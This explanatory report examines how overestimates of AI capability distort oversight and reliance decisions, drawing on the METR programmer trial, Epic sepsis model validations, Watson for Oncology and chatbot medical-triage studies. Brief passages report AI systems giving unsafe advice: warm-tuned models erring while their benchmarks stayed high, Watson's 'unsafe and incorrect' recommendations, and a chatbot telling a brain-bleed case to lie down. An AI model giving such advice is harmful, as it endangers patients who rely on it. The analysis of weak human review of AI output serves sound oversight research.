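# How overestimates of AI capability distort safety decisions

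## What counts as an overestimate of AI capability, and how can it change a safety decision?

An overestimate of AI capability is a belief that a system performs better at a given task, in given conditions, than measurement shows. Overestimates can change safety decisions because people use these beliefs to decide how far to rely on a system, how closely to check its work and which of its failures to prepare for. For example, in an early 2025 trial described by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, experienced open-source programmers worked on their own projects, with AI tools randomly allowed on some tasks and barred on others. They took 19% longer with the tools. According to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, they believed they had been about 20% faster.

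That gap is specific to the tools and months studied. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, and the ten returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the uncertainty ranged from 38% less to 9% more. The true gain was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which removed the tasks where it helped most. A manager who still quoted the 19% slowdown in 2026 would probably have been underestimating the tools, an error that forecasters of AI progress have often made.

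Whether a claim about AI capability is an overestimate depends on the task as much as the date. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalysed the 246 tasks of the first trial and found that the data were consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of them, so a programmer can infer very little about the next job from the average slowdown. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls AI performance "jagged" because in February 2026 leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still failed at counting the objects in a picture.

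Whether a belief about AI capability is an overestimate also depends on the conditions of use. One physician in *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* used software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes, and assumed it was accurate even in languages the physician did not speak. Strictly, this is an untested belief and not yet an overestimate, because nobody had compared the notes with what the patients said.

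It is hard to define when an AI system "works". *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions and finds problems with each. The first, fitness for the intended use, fails when that use is impossible, as with software meant to detect criminality from faces. The second, matching the vendor's claims, fails when the vendor has promised too little to solve the problem. The third, meeting everyone's expectations, is so broad that it covers most of AI ethics. A safety decision needs only a narrower comparison between what the decision-maker believed the system could do and what someone measured on the same task.

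### Four meanings of "performance"

Much confusion about AI capability comes from treating four quantities as one. A benchmark score is the result on a fixed set of test questions. Accuracy on real cases is how often the system is right in ordinary work. Performance with human users is how well people and the system do together. The effect on outcomes is the difference between results with and without the system.

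*Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a case in which these quantities diverged. A large language model (LLM), an AI trained on large amounts of text that answers in ordinary language, named the right condition 95% of the time when given medical scenarios written by doctors. People who consulted the model named the right condition 34% of the time, which was no better than people without it. Of the 61 percentage points lost, Raman and colleagues attribute 12 to the way ordinary people word their questions, 19 to the back-and-forth of conversation and 30 to what people did with the advice. The 95% figure, though measured correctly, becomes an overestimate only when somebody reads it as a forecast of what patients will gain.

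Benchmark scores can also fail to show that a model has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

### Measures of accuracy

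Many medical and security tools produce a risk score instead of an answer, and their makers usually advertise an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that the tool ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In an external validation, which tests a model on data from places or times not used to build it, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 on 894 women.

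AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but a woman who almost certainly had cancer would appear to have a risk below 1%. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUROC value is high enough to make a model "useful".

To act on a score, a hospital has to choose a threshold above which the tool raises an alert. Three more measures describe the tool's accuracy at that threshold. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is. If 500 of 1,000 people are ill, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 450 people correctly and 50 wrongly, so its PPV is 90%. If only ten of the 1,000 are ill, it flags nine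 correctly and 99 wrongly, and its PPV drops to about 8%. Hospital alarms such as the Epic sepsis model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, operate in conditions closer to the second case.

Choosing the threshold requires a judgement about harm, which these accuracy measures can't provide. For ADNEX, doctors often recommend advanced surgery at a 10% risk of cancer, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each cancer properly treated.

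### Reliance and trust

When a person makes a decision using AI advice, the outcome depends on how they use the advice as well as how accurate it is. People can over-rely on AI by following wrong advice, or under-rely on it by rejecting correct advice. A common explanation for overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

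In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues doubt that overreliance on AI should be called a bias. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. They overrelied on it less when its explanations were easier to check and when a correct answer paid more. People seem to have weighed the effort of checking against its benefit. If that is right, someone who skips a check may be making a sensible choice based on a wrong belief about the system, and correcting that belief would help more than urging vigilance.

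Vasconcelos and colleagues also report that overreliance is the most common error in such experiments, but it is not universal. In *AI, Take the Wheel (2026)*, quiz teams playing with two AI assistants missed 3.9% of their chances to be helped and were misled on 1.7% of the occasions when they started out right. When one assistant confirmed a team's wrong answer, teams missed 64.5% of their chances to be helped.

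The usual remedy is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how often the system is right. The idea comes from research on industrial automation. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment (2026)*, researchers typically test for it by varying a system's reliability and measuring how much people rely on it. High reliance on an accurate system can look like success in such a test. But *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance (2026)* fairly objects that a person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system gets good results without being able to tell right advice from wrong. A decision about checking a system's output requires both knowing how often the system fails and being able to recognise a failure.

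### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose that a person holding an AI output can either use it as it stands or check it first. Let *e* be the error rate, *L* the harm that an error does, *d* the share of errors that a check catches and *c* the cost of checking. Unchecked, the output costs *e* × *L* on average. With a check the person pays *c*, and the errors that slip through still cost (1 − *d*) × *e* × *L*. Checking is therefore the cheaper course when

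*d* × *e* × *L* > *c*.

The rule leaves out the work of repairing a caught error and the chance that a checker spoils a correct output. As an illustration, let *L* be 100, *c* be 2 and *d* be 1, so that a check catches every error. A user who believes the error rate is 1% expects a check to save 1 unit, less than the 2 it uses, and skips it. If the true rate is 10%, the check would have saved 10 units on average, so skipping it loses a net 8 units per output. The opposite mistake, believing the rate is 10% when it is 1%, wastes only 1 unit per output.

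Now let the checker catch half of the errors.

| Error rate (*e*) | Share caught (*d*) | *d* × *e* × *L* | Check? | Average cost unchecked | Average cost checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | No | 1 | 2 |
| 3% | 1 | 3 | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | Yes | 10 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3% | 0.5 | 1.5 | No | 3 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5 | Yes | 10 | 7 |

A manager can judge the AI correctly and still make a bad decision by overrating the checker. At a 3% error rate, the manager pays for a check that is not worth having. At 10%, the check is worthwhile, but the whole arrangement costs 7, not 2. If people could do the same work by hand, without error, for 6, a manager who believed the checker was perfect would wrongly adopt the AI.

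Expert reviewers can miss more than half of the errors in an AI's work. In *EduPanel (2026)*, experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. They missed 45% of even the largest planted errors.

Error rates near 10% are also plausible. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who used AI note-taking software, and 44% reported finding errors in 10–30% of the documentation. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor, so in the rule's terms *e* is high and *L* is low. Both can also be high, and the harm may fall on someone who has no say in the checking. Raji and colleagues report that Michigan's MIDAS algorithm falsely flagged over 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of the people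 accused filed for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

Lijo develops a version of the rule in which the worker also decides how long to check. The losses are lopsided, as in the example. A worker who believes the error rate to be *m* times lower than it is, and who still does some checking, loses κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes per task, where κ is the average time needed to find an error. If κ is five minutes and *m* is ten, the worker finishes about 12 minutes sooner, but dealing with the extra errors turns that into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A worker who believes the error rate to be ten times higher than it is loses only 7 minutes. Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer checking briefs with nine figures each. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared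 with none when it was told the true rate. Because the reviewer was a model with explicit costs in its instructions, this result supports the logic but is not evidence about people.

### Mistaken beliefs in a formal model

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give the fullest formal treatment of the same choice. Their worker can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and verify the result with some effort *s*. The net value of verifying is

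(1 − *p*) × *V* × φ(*s*) − *C*(*s*),

where *p* is the chance that the AI succeeds, *V* the worker's expected gain from redoing a failed task, φ(*s*) the chance that the effort exposes an error and *C*(*s*) the cost of the effort. These terms correspond to *e*, *L*, *d* and *c*. The model adds the option of refusing the AI altogether, and that changes what a false belief can do.

In the paper's main numerical example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%, and the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker. Handing the task over unchecked lowers the chance of success by ten points, a loss of 1.4 units, so it makes sense only if doing the task would take more than 1.4 units of effort. If the worker believes the AI succeeds 70% of the time, the apparent loss halves to 0.7. A worker who is bad at verifying, and for whom the task takes 1 unit of effort,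 should do it by hand but will now hand it over. The same belief shrinks the apparent error rate from 35% to 30%, which makes any given check look one-seventh less valuable and so discourages checking. If workers instead underestimate the AI's success rate at 60%, more of them keep the task, and both the harm and the benefit of the AI shrink.

Not every skipped check is due to an overestimate. In the model, a worker with accurate beliefs about the AI can still check less than the employer would want, because the worker has less at stake. In the same example, the difference between success and failure is worth 26 units to the institution, almost twice what it is worth to the worker. The empirical evidence is thin. Huang and colleagues apply the model to one clinician's readings of 38 cases and infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. But the clinician with AI was right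 on 15 cases and the AI alone on 14, so the estimate depends on a single case.

### Three distortions

Overreliance follows most directly from the rule. A user who underestimates the error rate *e* skips checks that were worth making, and so uses wrong outputs. Better information will help this user, but it will do little for one who skips checks because they have little stake in the result.

Misplaced oversight arises when an institution sets the rule for many people. The institution may estimate *e* too low for a whole class of tools and require no review. It may also estimate *d* too high, appoint a reviewer and treat the problem as solved, even though the reviewer catches fewer than half of the errors. Reviewing time is limited, so hours spent on outputs that rarely fail leave less time for the ones that do.

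Overestimating AI capability can lead people to dismiss risks. Someone who believes that a system hardly ever fails has little reason to ask what harm a failure would do. Inflated claims can also have this effect after they collapse, if people conclude that the technology is too weak to be dangerous. In 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control over highly intelligent systems "extremely premature", because such fears presuppose that the systems work. They had good evidence that many deployed products did not. But the failure of a benefits algorithm is little evidence of what a different system will be able to do three years later. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A company that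 had dismissed such abilities as hype would have put the risk at zero and seen no reason to pay for the safeguards.

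## How far do medical prediction tools fall short of their makers' figures?

Some medical prediction tools have matched their makers' figures in outside tests, and others have fallen far below them. The best-documented shortfall is the Epic sepsis model's. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018 to warn staff of sepsis early enough to treat it. The model uses each patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 several times an hour.

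Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis prediction tool. In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine reported an AUROC of 0.63 after testing it on about 38,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At the alert threshold they used, the tool caught 33% of sepsis cases and flagged nearly one patient in five. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

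Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team, and that ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one to cut false alarms. That is a fair point about the 12%, but it can't explain the AUROC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold. With a higher threshold, the model would also have caught even fewer cases, and caught them later. EHRIntelligence describes a study in which clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the higher thresholds.

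Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. To find them, staff would have had to review almost 7,000 flagged stays, or about 38 for each patient found. Whether that is worth doing depends on how long each review takes.

### Why the first version fell short

Much of the gap comes from what Epic counted as sepsis. The company used cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and hospitals differ in how they bill. It also set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that a model built this way learns to predict cases that clinicians have already recognised. But Singh also said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides were using different definitions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction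 Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this, citing another team that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and measured an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

A second problem is that the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the order can raise the score without giving the doctor new information. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined how much the model depended on such clues in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than a coin flip, when they also dropped scores from after clinicians had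 begun to test for sepsis or treat it. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

The model's use of clinicians' orders probably explains only part of that last drop. The record holds less data early in a stay, which makes any prediction harder. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop was 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so as a rough estimate, reliance on what clinicians were doing accounts for the other 0.06.

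Late alerts were a problem in live use too. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits in Houston during 2023. In half of the sepsis cases with an alert, the alert came after the sepsis had begun. Over a six-hour window, the alerts had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6%.

The third problem is the small number of development sites. Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from only three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. A later study covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals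 with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. The AUROCs at the nine hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range.

### Epic's other tools

The sepsis model is an unusually bad case among Epic's tools. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of 22 outside studies, covering more than 2.3 million patients, with Epic's own documentation.

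| What the tool predicts | Studies | AUROC in outside studies (95% interval) | Epic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 7 | 0.79 (0.76–0.80) | 0.80 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 3 | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) | 0.76–0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 (0.68–0.73) | 0.73 |
| Death, to guide end-of-life care | 3 | 0.76 (0.67–0.83) | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 (0.54–0.68) | 0.77 |
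| Death in intensive care | 1 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Admission from the emergency department | 1 | 0.84 | Not available |

Epic's claims for deterioration and for death in intensive care were almost exactly right. The readmission gap is small, and the two confidence intervals touch at 0.73 as printed, although Patel and colleagues call the gap a real shortfall on the grounds that the intervals don't overlap. One of the readmission studies also followed 467 patients on intravenous antibiotics at home, for whom the tool was close to useless (0.51). At one Duke hospital, the tool scored 0.76, better than Epic had claimed.

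The gap for the end-of-life tool also depends on which patients the researchers tested. Two of its three studies covered only cancer patients. The third covered 215,731 people aged 65 or older and measured 0.82, which would cut the gap from 0.13 to 0.07. A tool can match its maker's figure in a general population but score lower on a cancer ward, where nearly every patient is at high risk.

The pooled 0.65 for sepsis is less reliable than it looks. Nine of its 11 sites come from the nine-hospital study. The other two are both from the University of Michigan and cover overlapping periods, so some of the same stays probably count twice. The study that measured 0.83 with diagnosis codes isn't in the pool. There is little doubt that the sepsis tool fell short of its maker's figures, but a hospital could not have used 0.65 to predict its own result. The same is true of the averages for tools that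 did well. The deterioration index ranged from 0.63 among COVID patients in one study to 0.85 at one of the Yale hospitals.

### Version 2

Epic started work on a new sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. Version 2, released in 2022, uses a more flexible statistical method and adopts Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. Hospitals can also retrain the model on their own records.

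Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems after each had switched to version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. The AUROC was 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory and 0.92 at MetroHealth, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. By this measure the gap had largely closed, and at two of the four systems the model did better than Epic had claimed.

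Some of the apparent improvement since 2021 comes from a change in what researchers measured. Wong and colleagues left version 1 running in the background, and it scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients as version 2. In at least one health system, the old model reached the top of Epic's original range once researchers used the Sepsis-3 definition and included emergency patients who went home. Version 2 still scored higher at every site.

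One reason to doubt the new figures is that all four systems had tuned the model on their own patients, so the results might not carry over to a hospital that installs it as supplied. But Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston and got 0.86 by the usual method.

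The second is that clinicians could see the alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers identified sepsis partly by those orders, so an alert could have helped a patient meet their definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running a locally trained version silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, where no clinician saw the scores. They measured an AUROC of 0.89. It also held up when they kept only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics, the kind of test that version 1 had failed. It fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

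In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still had version 1, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2. The 0.63 figure may still be about right for version 1, but it underestimates version 2.

### What a good AUROC can hide

At Michigan, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.82, but only 13% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. There is no contradiction between the two figures. Wong and colleagues set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases, and at that threshold it correctly left 83% of the other patients unflagged. Sepsis occurred in 4.1% of the encounters they analysed. Out of 1,000 encounters, then, 41 involve sepsis, and the model flags about 25 of them and misses 16. It also flags 17% of the other 959, which is 163 people. That makes 188 flagged patients, of whom 25 have sepsis. As a formula,

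PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

= (0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) ≈ 0.13.

A flagged patient is about three times as likely to have sepsis as the average patient, so the alert is informative. But a nurse who took it to mean "this patient probably has sepsis" would be wrong almost seven times out of eight. Small changes in specificity have a large effect on PPV. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth (1.8%) as at Michigan, yet PPV was higher at MetroHealth, at 20%, because the model left 96% of unaffected patients unflagged.

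Epic's own figures showed that most of the tool's alerts would be false. Dutta and colleagues report that, at the same sensitivity, the company's tests gave a positive predictive value (PPV, the share of alerts that are correct) of 14% to 20%, and the four health systems measured 13% to 26%. A hospital that expected most alerts to be right may have inferred this from the AUROC, but Epic's PPV figures did not support it.

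The 13% figure also overstates how accurate the alerts are for the staff who handle them, because it counts each patient once. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the median Michigan patient had 93 scores. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff at Michigan would have to deal with about 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. At MetroHealth the number was 21. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

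Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual way of evaluating sepsis models is biased in the models' favour. For a patient who develops sepsis, their version of this method takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so it ignores any earlier false alarm. For other patients it takes the highest score of the whole stay, but most of them go home within hours and have little time to trigger a false alarm. When the researchers instead tested, hour by hour, whether a score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. Silencing repeat alerts lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm can suppress a later, correct one.

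The 0.62 may understate how well the model performs at other hospitals. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and got 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 over eight hours. Both groups had tuned the model locally, and neither averaged its results hour by hour as Tuttle and colleagues did. It's therefore hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the method of calculation.

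Easy cases can also raise an AUROC. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted. Very few of them had sepsis, and they are relatively easy to tell apart from septic patients. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for about three-quarters of the sepsis cases, the AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The lower figure is more relevant to doctors on the wards.

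The choice of sepsis definition can move AUROC and PPV in opposite directions. Under the definition Medicare uses for hospital quality reporting, the same model had an AUROC of 0.94, higher than under Sepsis-3. But only 1.2% of encounters met that definition, compared with 2.9% for Sepsis-3, and the PPV was lower, at 6.8% compared with 11.4%.

Finally, the four-system study left out some of the earliest cases. Epic advises hospitals to disregard version 2's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores are too erratic. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. This removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. The exclusion is reasonable for measuring how well the model predicts, since it had no usable score for these patients. But a hospital manager who wants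 to know what share of all sepsis patients will get a warning should count the excluded patients as misses, which lowers the model's sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

None of these figures measures whether patients do better. The one encouraging result Dutta and colleagues cite is a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced an alert based on the Epic model. They treat it with caution because the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are looking harder for sepsis record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if nobody's treatment improves.

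### Watson for Oncology

Outsiders could compare AUROCs for Epic's tools, but they had no such figure to check for IBM's Watson for Oncology, which hospitals in several countries adopted in the 2010s. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped to train Watson, which sorted a cancer patient's possible treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid. The main published evidence for it was how often it agreed with doctors.

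The best-known result for Watson for Oncology comes from Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018). *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* compared the tool with a panel of specialists in Bengaluru on 638 breast cancer cases and reported 93% agreement. Several of the researchers worked for IBM, which made Watson. They counted a case as agreement if the panel's choice was in either of Watson's top two categories, and the first comparison gave only 73%. The figure rose to 93% after the panel reconsidered the disputed cases, without seeing Watson's answers, to allow for treatments that had become available since its original decisions. Lee, Ahn and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology*, found 49% agreement for colon cancer at a South Korean hospital. The two studies covered different cancers under different health systems, so the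 difference between their results doesn't show that either figure is wrong. But even perfect agreement would not have shown that patients benefited, and a tool that always agreed with the specialists could not have improved their choices.

In July 2018, Ross and Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson for Oncology. According to the documents, the cause was training on a small number of invented patients instead of real ones. In one example, a lung cancer patient was already bleeding severely, and Watson suggested a drug that can cause serious haemorrhage. Memorial Sloan Kettering said this was a test case, not a real patient. IBM sold Watson for Oncology as decision support for doctors, without clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, although some later accounts describe it as cleared.

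## Do chatbots that pass medical exams help patients choose the right care?

In the most direct test so far, chatbots that pass medical exams did not help people choose the right care. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to work through medical scenarios as if they had the symptoms. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four other doctors had listed the conditions worth considering.

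The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site, such as the National Health Service's. The chatbot users chose the right level of care about as often as the control group did. Across both groups, 43% of the 2,400 responses were correct, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Fewer than 34.5% of the chatbot users named a relevant condition. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, which implies that a little under half of them did.

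### Where the right answers went missing

When given the whole scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. When a participant had to describe the scenario to them, they mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one in conversation | Chose the right level of care, alone |
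|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Command R+ did the worst of the three models when tested alone but the best in conversation. The differences in conversation are within the margin of error, but a buyer who ranked the models by their solo scores would have learned nothing about which works best with patients.

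This first loss came partly from people leaving out information. Bean and colleagues examined 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opened with only some of the necessary information. Only seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

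The second loss came after the models had answered. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking from the suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so participants could barely tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. The share of cases with a relevant condition fell from about 69% in the conversations to under 34.5% in the final answers, and this drop made up a little over half of the total loss.

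The scoring probably exaggerates the fall from 94.9% to 34.5%. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so anyone who named fewer conditions had fewer chances to be right. The choice of care doesn't have this problem, and the gap there was much smaller. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, and their users did in at most 44.2%. So even on their own, the models were mediocre at the decision that matters most to a patient.

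### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict this

Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions as the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the human pass mark. But these scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the matching scenario. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

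An exam question gives the important findings in medical language, along with a short list of possible answers. The participants had to decide which details of a scenario to type and which of the chatbot's suggestions to believe, and MedQA doesn't test either step.

Many developers use a second LLM to play the patient, which is cheaper than recruiting people and at least involves a conversation. Bean and colleagues tried this in 300 conversations, with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, so a developer who relied on them would have expected much better results than real users got. The simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care. Their success on a scenario predicted people's choice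 of care only weakly, and didn't predict at all whether people would name a relevant condition. A likely reason is that one LLM playing every patient picks out much the same details each time, while real people vary in what they pick out.

The experiment has its own limits. The participants weren't ill, and each was paid £2.25. People in real pain might describe it more carefully, or might panic. The scenarios covered common conditions, which search engines handle well, and chatbots might have more of an advantage with rare ones. Most importantly, the data come from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with current models and human participants and published the results, so the 34.5% figure applies to the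 chatbots of 2024 and may underestimate today's.

### Trials with real patients

If patients leave out important details, the chatbot can ask for them, as a doctor would. Google's AMIE does this. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE took histories by text chat from patients with urgent concerns at an academic primary care practice, then discussed possible diagnoses with them. Its diagnoses and care plans were similar in overall quality to those of the practice's doctors, even though it couldn't see medical records. This is encouraging, but a feasibility study can't show whether the patients got better care than they would have otherwise.

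The evidence that such a chatbot can save doctors time is stronger. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and carers at two hospitals in western China. Some of them talked to a chatbot called PreA for about three and a half minutes before seeing a specialist, who received the chatbot's report. Their consultations averaged 3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41 minutes without PreA, and patients found it easier to communicate with the doctor.

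The specialists rated PreA's reports at 3.69 out of 5 for coordinating care, against 1.73 for the usual report. That comparison overstates PreA's advantage, because the usual report contained only the patient's age and sex. The chat also took longer than the 1.27 minutes it saved, so patients spent more time in total. That may well be worthwhile where specialists are scarce. But everyone in the trial had already come to see a specialist, so the trial didn't test whether a chatbot helps people decide where to go.

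Another remedy is to teach people how to use the chatbot. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, randomly assigned 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces to consult a chatbot with or without short video lessons on topics such as how to start the conversation. Evaluators used the transcripts to score how aware participants were of their own health needs. The average was 2.95 out of 5 with the lessons and 2.34 without. People who had the lessons also had longer conversations. This suggests that short lessons could recover some of what Bean and colleagues' participants lost. It doesn't show that the chatbot itself helped, because the trial had no group without one. A comparison with doctors wasn't feasible because the area had too few of them and they were reluctant to have their consultations recorded.

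### Newer models and the choice of care

Researchers have tested newer models on written cases, without patients. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, on 45 cases. The cases came from real people who had asked an online community whether they needed care, and the models had to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no more accurate overall than older ones.

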